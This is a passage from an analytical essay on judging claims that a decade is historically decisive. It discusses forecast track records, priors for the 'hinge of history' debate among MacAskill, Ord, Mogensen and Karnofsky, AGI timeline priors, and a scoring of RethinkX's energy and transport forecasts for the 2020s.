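The same distinction applies to a longer list. MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* names periods that might have looked like the hinge of history to people living through them, including the births of the great religions, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. At most one of these can have been the most influential time ever, so that claim would have been wrong about nearly all of them. But most of them did shape the centuries that followed. Someone who said in 1520 that the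 quarrel over Martin Luther would matter for a very long time would have been right.

### Studies that score many forecasts

Researchers have scored forecasts in larger numbers, because a dozen famous cases can't show how good people are at predicting the distant future. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. They also looked for evidence that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found none.

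Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, reported that this came from a spreadsheet error. They had mistaken a column describing how each forecaster arrived at a prediction for a record of who was an expert, which the data set didn't include. They accepted the correction. The study therefore doesn't support the popular claim that AI researchers know no more about timing than anyone else. The error doesn't affect the cluster of forecasts at about twenty years, which is a fair reason to be wary of the next forecast that AI is twenty years away. The cluster is less relevant to forecasts of three or five years, which were never as common.

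Older forecasts about technology in general have a mixed record. In 2022 Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy working with Karnofsky, scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding the predictions it judged ambiguous, it found that Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time and Heinlein about a third. Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had thought very likely to appear in the last third of the twentieth century. Reviewers judged that fewer than half had appeared in time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

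These percentages are hard to apply to a decisive-decade claim. Most of the predictions concerned a single invention, such as a new kind of telephone, and came true if that invention appeared. A decisive-decade claim must also be right about size, persistence and choice. In addition, a success rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were, because someone who predicts that people will still drive cars in thirty years will score well without any foresight.

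Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed past exercises that made forecasts ten or more years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) to learn how far to trust them. His main finding was that we can learn very little from them. The forecasts were often too vague to check, and the forecasters rarely gave probabilities and had little incentive to be accurate. In most cases nobody could compare their results with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing changes. People who cite "the poor record of long-range forecasting" are usually claiming more than this research can show, because nobody has measured the record well enough to call it good or bad.

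### Why the surviving record misleads

People enjoy collecting failed alarms. Magazines revived von Foerster's paper in October 2026 because its deadline was absurd and near, and they have no reason to run a feature on a warning that turned out to be sound. In a 2019 post, MacAskill argues that people often overrate the dangers of new technology, and his examples include nuclear power, bicycles, trains and genetically modified crops. A list of dangers that people underrated would be just as easy to make, starting with asbestos, tobacco and leaded petrol. Neither list shows how often alarms turn out to be wrong, because each leaves out the cases on the other.

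Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment for the European Environment Agency and concluded that only four were clearly false. Their review shows how readily people call an alarm false without checking. The other 84 alarms were not necessarily correct, though, because scientists were still debating some of them.

Some predicted disasters don't happen because people heed the warning. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that wheat-eating countries would run short of food within a few decades unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in air. Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to do it in 1909, and industry soon used it on a huge scale. Crookes's warning was conditional, so it should not be counted as a failed prediction of famine.

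Before accepting this excuse, the assessor should ask whether anyone took the action the speaker demanded, and whether it was big enough to matter. The excuse fails for Snow. Governments signed treaties on nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the superpowers' arsenals grew through the decade, and the bombs he predicted would go off still didn't. The excuse partly holds for von Foerster, because he and his students called for the birth rate to be cut by half, and SciTechDaily reports that it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. But their *Science* paper probably doesn't deserve the credit. Nautilus attributes the change to rising living standards, and there is no sign that the paper influenced parents.

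The surviving records can also overstate how often such claims came true. We have Li Si's speech because Qin won and a court historian, Sima Qian, wrote about the winners a century later. The six defeated kings presumably had advisers too, some of whom may well have promised a unique chance of victory. If their speeches had survived, the table might contain six more failed claims.

Nobody announced some other turning points. Cohen says "nobody knew" that population growth had peaked, though the peak mattered far more than most events that people call historic. Such cases mean that a decade can be decisive without anyone having said so, but they don't affect the share of announcements that come true, which is what an assessor needs to judge a claim.

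### Whether history only seems to speed up

Many claims of a decisive period, from Henry Adams onward, rest on the impression that great events are coming faster and faster. Schmidhuber shows how strong this pattern can look by counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. He places the spread of modern humans from Africa 512 lifetimes before that year, the bow and arrow 256, agriculture 128 and writing 64. Each gap is half the previous one, and the pattern continues to the personal computer and the World Wide Web, half a lifetime before 2040. If the gaps keep halving, they shrink to zero in 2040.

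He then suggests that the pattern may come from the way people remember. Suppose a history book gives one chapter each to the periods between one and two lifetimes ago, two and four lifetimes ago, and four and eight lifetimes ago. If each chapter features one great event, the events will get closer together toward the present even if the world changed at a steady pace, so readers at any date would think history was about to converge.

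Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who notes that Columbus's voyage came 48 years after Western printing (about 1444), and the Reformation 24 years after that. If each gap is half the one before, the next gaps should be 12 years, 6 years, 3 years and so on. All the gaps add up to 96 years, so this historian would expect history to converge in 1540.

Schmidhuber offers this as a possibility and doesn't claim to have proved it. He also warns readers that he has a personal stake, since he was born in 1963, shouldn't expect to live long past 2040, and would very much like to see the predicted event. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who puts the merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, supports his case with milestones chosen by several historians. Schmidhuber points out that these historians are all our contemporaries, so they may share the same bias.

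Memory can distort a list of milestones, but it distorts counts much less. The acceleration von Foerster described was real, for example, but he wrongly assumed it would continue. An assessor should therefore give little weight to arguments that depend on a list of great events, and ask instead for a measured series, such as output, population or machine speed, along with evidence about what drives it.

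### What base rate the table supports

Of the eight claims in the table with a clear outcome, two (25%) came true. If the four unclear claims all fail, the share will be 2 in 12, or 17%, and if they all come true, it will be half. Even if the eight cases were a random sample, the usual 95% interval would run from about 3% to 65%, and these are famous cases rather than random ones. They also aren't independent, because von Foerster, Ehrlich and U Thant all worried about the same population growth, so they partly made the same mistake. Counting those three as a single failure raises the share to 2 in 6.

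These figures overstate the support for the test claim, which requires timing, size, persistence and choice all at once. Einstein's letter got the timing and size right and even underestimated the weapon, which he thought might be too heavy for an aircraft. But he did not claim that choices made in the next few years would settle whether atomic energy helped or harmed humanity. Li Si did claim that one choice would settle everything, but that part of his forecast has the least support. Judged strictly, none of the eight clearly passes on all four.

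Eight failures in a row are weaker evidence than they sound. If one claim in five were true, a run of eight failures would still occur about one time in six. If half were true, it would occur only one time in 256. The table supports a base rate of very roughly a quarter for claims that an enormous change will arrive on time. It suggests a rate below about 30% for the full decisive-decade claim but sets no lower limit, so that rate could be one in ten or one in a million.

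## Setting a starting probability

Past announcements can't show how low the base rate for a full decisive-decade claim might be. Philosophers have instead tried to estimate it from the length of human history and the number of people in it. Their answers range from one in a million trillion to one in twenty. Much of that gap exists because they are answering different questions, and an assessor who separates the questions can still get a usable prior.

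### MacAskill's argument from the size of the future

MacAskill starts from a principle Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, under which you treat yourself as a random member of a group before considering any evidence about your place in it. If m of the group's n members have some property, your prior for having it is m/n. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing else relevant should put the chance of being one of the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

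The hinge claim, in MacAskill's wording, is that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests reading "the very most influential" as the top million. To estimate the total, he notes that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. At a billion people per century, that makes 10,000 trillion people. If humanity also settled one in a thousand of the Milky Way's stars, with as many people at each, there would be a trillion trillion (10^24). The prior is then

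10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18

or one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. The exact total doesn't matter to the argument. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is still one in 100 million.

A tiny prior isn't enough to reject a claim, because we often come to believe things that were very improbable beforehand. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet when someone deals the cards face up we believe the order we see. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is more like dealing the pack in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the diamonds, and so on. A shuffled pack is as likely to come out in that order as in any other, but the perfect order has a rival explanation, that nobody shuffled the pack. Even if we had given that only a one-in-a-thousand chance beforehand, it would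 be a far more likely explanation than luck. He calls a claim "fishy" when it has a rival explanation of this kind.

The rival explanation for the hinge claim is bad reasoning. MacAskill compares two products:

P(we reason badly) × P(we seem to live at the hinge, if we reason badly)

P(we reason well) × P(we seem to live at the hinge, if we reason well)

The chance that we live at the most influential time in history is tiny if hardly anyone does. The chance that we wrongly believe we do is probably much larger, because of salience bias and because people who want more done about extinction risk, among whom MacAskill counts himself, have a motive to overrate it. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* also raises the possibility that later civilisations would run many simulations of their most important period, so that people who seem to live in it are probably in a simulation.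 MacAskill gives this less weight than the more ordinary explanation that some arguments for our time being the most influential are weak.

The card argument is a good reason for modesty, but it depends on the low prior. If one century in twenty were a hinge, the second product would no longer be tiny, and a real hinge would be a fairly ordinary alternative to bad reasoning as an explanation.

### How much evidence the low prior demands

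As a formula, the Bayes factor is:

Bayes factor = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if it is false)

It works on odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

A footnote in MacAskill's chapter instead defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence, which is the odds after the evidence. His calculation uses the correct meaning, so the error doesn't affect it. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 means raising the odds from about 1:100,000,000 to 1:9, which takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million. MacAskill rounds this to 10 million.

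For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.05) has a Bayes factor of about 3, under certain assumptions, and statisticians call a Bayes factor of 100 "decisive". The arguments for the time of perils and for value lock-in are informal, and few outside critics have examined them in depth. MacAskill doesn't see how they could carry three million times the weight of a good trial.

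MacAskill's 2019 post includes a calculation that an assessor can use with any prior. If a century that is not the hinge has a 1% chance of producing convincing signs that it is, the Bayes factor for such signs can't exceed 1/0.01, or 100. He considers 1% conservative, given how many past eras looked momentous to the people in them.

Because nobody today can expect to pass money to people a million years from now, MacAskill also considers the narrower claim that we are among the most influential people who will live over the next 1,000 years. If 100 billion people live over those 1,000 years, the prior for being among the top million is 1 in 100,000. He still thinks the claim is unlikely, and harder to argue for than the original. Humanity lives on one planet and its economy is growing unusually fast, but both facts may well hold for the next few centuries too, so they don't set our century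 apart.

A forum post, *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, counts periods over the same 1,000 years and gets a much higher probability. If the coming millennium contains one 20-year period in which donors ought to spend rather than save, the chance that we are in it is 20/1,000, or 1 in 50. That is low enough to justify scepticism, but evidence with a Bayes factor of 49 would bring it to even odds. The probability is 2,000 times the earlier figure because it includes everyone alive during the right 20 years, rather than only the top million people.

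### Whether influence keeps rising

MacAskill's other argument is meant to work whatever prior one starts with. He defines people's influence as the good they can do by spending directly, and he argues that it has risen through history, mainly because people have gained knowledge and opportunities. Both will probably keep growing, so later people should have more influence than we do. MacAskill notes that an educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. Even in 1970, scientists had not developed the idea of nuclear winter, and philosophers had hardly begun to study the ethics of creating people. He expects our successors to find similar gaps in what we know. For instance, we don't know how well civilisation would recover from a catastrophe or how to forecast reliably more than a few years ahead.

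Mogensen doubts that MacAskill's evidence shows influence rising over time. MacAskill mostly compares us with earlier people and says little about whether they had more influence than their own ancestors. That leaves only the claim that we have more influence than everyone before us, which also has a low prior under the self-sampling assumption. Mogensen also finds it surprising that influence should rise at all, because causes run forward in time and earlier people shape what later people can do.

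One commenter on the 2019 post argued that influence can fall as knowledge spreads. The founders of AI research discussed its dangers from the beginning, so someone in the 1950s who took those dangers seriously could have started the field of AI safety. Founding a field does far more good per person than making an established one 1% bigger. *Some initial thoughts* questions the moral half of the argument, suggesting that societies closer to our time may look wiser only because they think more like us.

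MacAskill improves on von Foerster by explaining what drives his trend, and knowledge probably will keep growing. But extrapolating a trend assumes that nothing will interrupt it, and extinction or lock-in would interrupt this one, so the trend is weak evidence against either. It is even weaker evidence about a ten-year window, because we can infer little from four centuries of gains about how one decade will differ from the next. A great deal could also be settled in the 2030s, even if more is settled in the 2090s.

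### Ord's declining prior

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill spread the probability of being the most influential century evenly over a million expected centuries, or over the first 100,000 of them. This gave our century a prior of 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on the risks of human extinction and collapse, agreed in the comments that the evidence probably couldn't overcome this prior. But he thought the prior was wrong and largely determined MacAskill's conclusion.

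Ord objects that the future has no known end. He argues that when a range extends indefinitely in one direction, people should use a prior that declines in that direction instead of choosing an end point and spreading the probability evenly up to it. A declining prior also suits this subject because extinction or permanent lock-in would make a century extraordinarily influential, and if either happens early, it cannot happen again later.

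Suppose that such an event has the same chance, h, in every century that begins without its having happened. This chance is the hazard rate. If we knew h, the probability that the event first came in century n would be h(1 − h)^(n−1), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Since we don't know h, we need a prior for it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. On that assumption, after n periods without the event, its chance in the next period is

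1/(n + 2)

An easy way to remember the formula is to add two imaginary observations to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. This gives one occurrence in n + 2 observations.

Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to hazard rates near 0 and near 1, because he thinks these more likely than rates in between. It amounts to adding only half an imaginary occurrence and half an imaginary failure, so the chance becomes 0.5/(n + 1), or

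1/(2n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no such event has happened in that time, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for the coming century, and the Jeffreys version about 1 in 4,000. Ord argues for measuring time in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so he treats the next century as a twentieth of human history. This raises the chances to 1 in 20 and 1 in 40, and he thinks the available evidence could easily raise them above 10%.

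Ord also describes his prior as giving equal chances to centuries 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. That is right only if we assume at the start of each span that the event hasn't happened yet. At the beginning of history, Laplace's rule gives about a 91% chance that the event happens in the first ten centuries, 8% in the next ninety and 0.9% in the nine hundred after those. Later in the same thread, Ord says that the probability of the event happening in century n falls roughly with the square of n, which is accurate. A difficulty with this rule is that it makes a record of 2,000 centuries without the event very improbable.

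### MacAskill's objections and Ord's answers

MacAskill replied that the result depends on when the count starts. Counting from the first mammals, the first humans, the first cities, the industrial revolution or the information age gives a different prior each time. Ord agreed that a vague starting point is a problem, but said it matters less when we count people, because populations were tiny for so long.

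Historical estimates partly support him. According to the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, about 9 billion of the roughly 117 billion people ever born were born before 8000 BC. Starting the count in 8000 BC instead of 190,000 BC removes only about 8% of the total. Starting in 1750 removes more than 80%, so the choice between prehistory and the industrial age still makes a large difference.

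MacAskill next objected to using Laplace's rule for superlatives. Under the rule, the first human would assign a 50% chance to "I am the strongest person ever", even knowing that billions of people would follow. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule there, because it suits cases where nobody knows how many people there will be, or where an event can happen at most once. Another commenter illustrated the distinction by saying that the first year in which anyone is called Steve needs a different prior from the year with the most Steves.

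MacAskill also found that the probabilities don't add up. If there will be exactly three people, Laplace's rule gives a total chance that one of them is the most influential of

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

although one of them must be. Ord's answer about superlatives covers this case as well. The rule describes an event that may never happen, and the missing quarter is the chance that three periods pass without it. A total of 3/4 is an error for "most influential person" and perfectly sensible for "extinction".

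The hardest objection for Ord was that Laplace's rule treats broad and narrow events alike. It gives a lock-in of fascist values the same probability as a lock-in of any values, and someone could list enough kinds of lock-in that the rule would make at least one of them nearly certain. Ord proposed first estimating how long each event would take to have an even chance of occurring, with longer times for narrower events, and then using the rule only to update that estimate as time passes. This removes the contradiction, but the resulting probability depends heavily on the first estimate, which the rule can't supply.

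Ord objected that the even prior rules out too much. If humanity died out this century, nobody would be surprised to learn that this century was among the most influential. A prior that makes such influence almost impossible must therefore make extinction this century almost impossible too, and counting possible future people can't show that extinction is so unlikely.

Ord had also argued that anyone unsure which prior to use should mix them, and that giving his even a modest weight would keep the overall probability well above MacAskill's figure. A later comment pointed out that the long uneventful record is evidence against Ord's prior. Someone might begin with equal confidence in Laplace's rule and in a rival prior under which the event almost never happens. After 2,000 centuries without the event, their confidence in Laplace's rule would fall to about 1 in 2,000, and the rule would add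 only about 1 in 4 million to the chance for the next century. If history is instead divided into 20 blocks of lives, the rule would add about 1 in 500. Ord accepted that this way of mixing might "lessen or eliminate" the effect he had described.

Ord argues persuasively that the prior should decline with time and that nobody can dismiss extinction or lock-in this century by counting people, but his 5% figure is much less well supported.

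### Mogensen on an uncertain future

MacAskill's wording of the hinge claim assumes that an astronomical number of people will follow us. Mogensen points out that if we knew this claim was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent, since the claim entails that humanity survives. Parfit meant something close to the opposite. He called the period dangerous because he thought humanity might not survive it.

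Mogensen considers a repair: say only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. People who fear extinction can accept this, since even a modest chance of a vast future makes the average vast. But the repair changes the prior. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. If we knew N, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/N. When N is uncertain, we have to average that chance over its possible values:

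P = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

where E stands for the expected value. It is tempting to use 1/E(N), but this can be a very different number. If N is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, its average is 505 and 1/E(N) is about 0.002, whereas E(1/N) is about 0.05, some 25 times as large.

In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. N would then be 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the starting probability. The other 90% of cases can only add to that figure, which is already thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

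Nearly all of that 1 in 77,000 comes from futures in which humanity soon ends, so it hardly raises the chance that we are unusually influential within a long history. In a note he added to his post in March 2020, MacAskill explained that he was testing the combined claim that ours is the most influential time and that an enormous future lies ahead. The low prior remains a problem for anyone who thinks that our choices will probably carry humanity through a unique danger to a vast future, because that view includes both claims. A plain warning of extinction such as Coxon's claims that history will be short, so the low prior doesn't count against it, and the starting probability for such a warning is a hazard rate.

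### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky's 2021 post *Forecasting transformative AI* examined the common reaction that a claim is too wild to believe. He thinks this reaction usually rests on a simple way of looking at things that makes the claim improbable. For example, a founder who says their startup will be the next Google has to explain how it differs from all the other startups whose founders thought the same. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how strong a burden of proof applied to his own estimate of a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in one sense or another.

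Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, a prior spread evenly across all centuries gives each one a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the probability is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky adds facts that don't depend on a theory about AI. If humanity's future is vast, we live very near its beginning, and most of the growth in population and technology is recent. He thinks it is reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, that is about 1 in 1,000 per century.

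He describes the remaining gap as about a hundredfold, but moving from 1 in 1,000 to between 15% and 30% takes a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430. This is more than statisticians require for "decisive" evidence, but far smaller than 10 million. Evidence that AI will transform the world this century would not be enough to close the gap, because later upheavals could matter just as much. If there are nine of them, the chance that this one matters most is only one in ten.

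One commenter on MacAskill's post disputed that being early makes influence unsurprising, because it is astonishing for a random person in a vast history to live so near the start. Perhaps we were lucky, the future is short, or early people have less influence than they seem to. MacAskill agrees that earlier generations deserve more weight and doesn't think it matters much whether one calls this part of the prior or a response to evidence.

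Some of MacAskill's own reasoning gives nearly the same figure as Karnofsky's. He calculates that if the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore end well before then. He says that anyone who thinks it at least 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should give at least 10% to the idea that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Divided evenly among 100 centuries, that 10% is again 1 in 1,000 for each. In 2019 his final estimate for this century was between 0.1% and 1%, though he admitted that the range felt "very made-up". A commenter who averaged several simple priors reached 2% for the next ten centuries together, or 1 in 500 for each. These people had read one another, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. Still, once they account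 for our living early and in a period of fast growth, most of their enormous disagreement disappears, and the estimates range from about 0.1% to Ord's 5% per century.

### From a century to a decade

Dividing a century's prior by ten suits a claim about which decade is the most influential. A claim that something will happen for the first time in the next ten years needs a hazard rate, and the table shows the results of Ord's two rules. All the figures are illustrative, and they assume that the event would settle the long-run direction of human life and hasn't happened yet.

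| Count begins | Periods without the event (n) | Laplace, 1/(n + 2) | Jeffreys, 1/(2n + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With *Homo sapiens* | 20,000 decades | 0.005% | 0.0025% |
| 1760, early in the industrial revolution | 26.6 decades | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 1946, early in the nuclear and computer age | 8 decades | 10% | 5.6% |
| With the first human births | 90 blocks of 1.3 billion births | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The last row measures a decade by births. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024), using UN data, gives 132 million births for 2024, or about 1.3 billion in ten years. That is about 1% of PRB's total of 117 billion births in human history. The total is a guess for most of prehistory. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* argues that it is far too small, and a larger total would lower the percentage.

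The 10% in the table is especially doubtful because Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance to the first period, before any time has passed. Someone applying it in 1946 would have had to give a 50% chance that the next ten years would be decisive. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found the same fault when he used the rule to forecast AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and no more expensively. Counting from 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI at a meeting at Dartmouth College, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it also implies a 50% chance that they would have built it in their first year.

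Davidson replaced that 50% with estimates based on how often ambitious technologies succeed. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives a 4% chance by 2036. When he also measured effort by the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, his central estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. With the same correction to the table, so that someone in 1946 gave the first decade a 1 in 30 chance instead of 1 in 2, the figure for the coming decade would be 1/(30 + 8), or 2.6%.

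The length of a "trial" can matter too. *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a discussion of Davidson's work, notes that Laplace's rule gives very different answers for the first years of a project depending on whether a trial lasts a day, a year or 30 years. After eighty years, the choice matters much less. Counting from 1946 in years instead of decades raises the 10% only to 11%. A comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* argues that a "first trial" for AGI isn't a meaningful idea. That is a good reason not to treat these percentages as measurements, but an assessor still needs a starting probability and can at least choose a rule that fits the claim.

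### Matching the prior to the claim

In the podcast interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill distinguished the idea that the present decides nearly everything from the idea that resources do the most good now. Claims about a decisive decade raise further questions, and each needs its own starting probability.

| Claim | Prior that fits | Starting value |
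|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential of a trillion trillion people | Even chance for every person | 1 in a million trillion |
| This is the best of the next 100 decades in which to spend | Even chance for every decade | 1% |
| This is the most important century for launching a galaxy-wide civilisation | Karnofsky's, allowing for our early place in history | 0.1% |
| A once-only event such as extinction or lock-in comes this decade | Hazard rate that falls as uneventful time passes | About 1% to 10%, counting births or starting in 1760 or 1946 |
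| AGI arrives by 2036 | Davidson's, from the effort spent so far | 8%, within a range of 1% to 18% |

The test claim about 2026 to 2035 matches none of these exactly. It requires the decade to set a direction that lasts fifty years, not forever, and several past decades could have done that. Any that did make the claim more probable. Under the general form of Laplace's rule, after s occurrences in n periods, the chance of another in the next period is (s + 1)/(n + 2). An assessor who thinks one decade since 1760 largely settled the fifty years after it would get 7% instead of 3.5%.

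Other considerations lower the number. The rates in the table of decades cover every cause, while the test claim is only about AI. Davidson's 8% is specific to AI but covers only timing, and the test claim also requires size, persistence and choice. His threshold of AGI is more demanding than a quarter of paid work, though, so 8% is not a strict upper limit. The steady growth of the past two centuries made Karnofsky especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. A starting probability between 1% and 10% seems defensible for the test claim, and 3% is reasonable for someone who needs a single figure.

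A prior borrowed from the wrong claim can determine the conclusion before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose a sceptic applies MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100 million to the test claim, although that figure belongs to a claim about the most influential people in a very long history. Evidence that is 30 times more likely if the test claim is true would raise the sceptic's probability to only 3 in 10 million, but it would raise a starting probability of 3% to 48%. The sceptic's mistake is to treat "decisive for fifty years" as though it could be true of only one decade. If three of the about 27 decades since 1760 had met that standard, the base rate would be 11%, even though at most one of them could be the most influential decade ever.

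Someone who starts at 10% needs evidence with a total Bayes factor of 9 to bring the test claim to even odds. Someone who starts at 3% needs about 32, and someone who starts at 1% needs 99.

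## Scoring the forecasts that the 2020s would be transformative

Nobody can score a claim about 2026 to 2035 yet, but people made similar claims about the 2020s, and almost seven years of that decade are over. One of the boldest came from RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts how new technologies displace old ones. In *Rethinking Humanity* (2020), its founders, James Arbib and Tony Seba, wrote that "the 2020s will be the most disruptive decade in history". They expected converging technologies to overturn the five sectors that support the world economy (information, energy, food, transport and materials) and costs to fall at least tenfold. People would then have to choose, they wrote, between an "Age of Freedom", in which nobody need be poor, and a new dark age.

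This is a full decisive-decade claim because it covers timing, size, persistence and choice. It is also unusually easy to check because RethinkX published numerical forecasts with dates for transport, food and energy.

### How to score a forecast

The assessor starts by copying out every statement that has a date and something to count, such as "sales of new petrol cars will end by 2024". "Transport will change completely" is left out because it has neither.

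The next step is to set a pass mark before looking up the result. A reasonable mark is three-quarters of the predicted change, so a forecast of an 80% fall passes if the actual fall is at least 60%. Anyone scoring these forecasts in 2026 already knows roughly how the decade has gone, so they can't set the mark entirely blind, but they can at least apply the same mark to every forecast, whether or not they like it.

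Many of the deadlines fall in 2030. For these, the assessor can work out how far steady progress would have gone by now and apply the same mark to that. RethinkX would object that this is unfair to forecasts of adoption, because new products spread along an S-curve, slowly at first and then very fast. The objection is reasonable, and the assessor can meet it by using the forecaster's own intermediate dates. If there aren't any, the right verdict may be "too early to say".

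Each forecast also needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as assuming that nothing changes or that the recent trend continues. A forecaster who beats neither baseline has added nothing to what anyone could quickly work out.

Finally, the assessor should compare the forecaster's reason with what happened. A forecast can be right for the stated reason, right for another reason, or wrong. The difference matters because we can't observe the next decade, so we have to rely on the forecaster's reasoning about it.

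### Solar power and batteries

Dorr and Seba (2020), in *Rethinking Energy 2020-2030*, assumed that the cost of building solar plants in the United States would fall by 12% a year through the 2020s, onshore wind by 5.5% and battery storage by 15%. Over ten years these rates compound to

- solar: 1 − 0.88^10 = 72%
- wind: 1 − 0.945^10 = 43%
- batteries: 1 − 0.85^10 = 80%

These rates were lower than those of the previous decade, when costs fell by 16.1%, 6.2% and 19.7% a year. If that trend had continued, costs would have fallen by a further 83%, 47% and 89% over the next ten years.

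The battery forecast has been fairly accurate. Arbib and Seba put the price of batteries at around $150 per kilowatt-hour in 2020, and a 15% annual fall would bring that to $67 in 2025. The research firm BloombergNEF's 2025 survey found a worldwide average of $70 for stationary storage packs, the kind Dorr and Seba were forecasting. The old trend would have given $50. Prices rose in 2022, when lithium became expensive. The 2025 average for packs across all uses was still $108.

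How accurate the solar forecast looks depends on the data used. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average cost of building a large solar plant worldwide fell from $883 per kilowatt in 2020 to $691 in 2024. After inflation, that is a fall of about a third, compared with the 40% that Dorr and Seba's rate implies. But their forecast was for the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's median cost for large American plants was about $1,400 per kilowatt in 2020 and much the same in 2023, a fall of only about 13% after inflation, compared with the forecast's 32%. A forecast of no change would have been more accurate. Solar panels became much cheaper, but American developers also pay for labour, land, grid connections and tariffs.

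Mainstream forecasters were far more cautious. BloombergNEF, as reported in PV Tech's *Falling battery costs to enable wind and solar generation to hit 50%*, expected wind and solar to supply half the world's electricity by 2050, with the cost of solar electricity falling 71%. Dorr and Seba expected a fall of that size 20 years sooner, by 2030, though they were forecasting the cost of building solar plants rather than the cost of the electricity.

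Dorr and Seba were much less successful at predicting what cheaper equipment would do to the rest of the industry. They wrote that coal, gas and nuclear plants would become "stranded" in the 2020s, losing their value before the end of their working lives, and that no new investment in them was rational. American coal plants did generate about a third less electricity in 2024 than in 2019. But coal, gas and nuclear together still supplied about three-quarters of American electricity in 2024, according to the Energy Information Administration. That year Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner would restart it, and by 2025 makers of gas turbines had orders stretching years ahead.

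Dorr and Seba called their study a "limit scenario", not a forecast. They wanted to show that solar, wind and batteries could supply all electricity by 2030, and the fact that this hasn't happened doesn't refute the claim that it could. But they also called the disruption inevitable and dated the stranding to the 2020s, so that part is a forecast. The press release, RethinkX's *New Report* (2020), went further, with the phrase "bankrupting coal, gas and nuclear power companies". The assessor should score the study's wording and treat the press release as a separate claim.

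### Driverless transport

RethinkX based its transport forecast on the fact that private cars stand idle most of the day. In *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, Arbib and Seba (2017) reasoned that a driverless electric taxi could be used at least ten times as much and last 500,000 miles, which would make a ride four to ten times cheaper per mile than buying a new car. They expected people to stop buying cars, which would force dealers, repair shops and petrol stations to close. Owning a car would then become even less convenient, and more people would give theirs up.

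*Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* predicted that regulators would widely approve driverless cars in 2021 and that fleets of them would provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030. It also predicted that the country would need only 44 million vehicles instead of 247 million, and that world oil demand would fall from 100 million barrels a day in 2020 to about 70 million in 2030.

Arbib and Seba's final deadlines are still four years off, but they also predicted that by 2024 sales of new combustion cars would end and car dealers would disappear. Americans bought about 16 million new cars and light trucks in 2024, and about nine in ten had a combustion engine. The dealers' trade association counted nearly 17,000 franchised dealerships. Both forecasts were wrong, and assuming no change would have been far more accurate. Oil demand, which they expected to fall, has instead risen, reaching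 about 104 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency.

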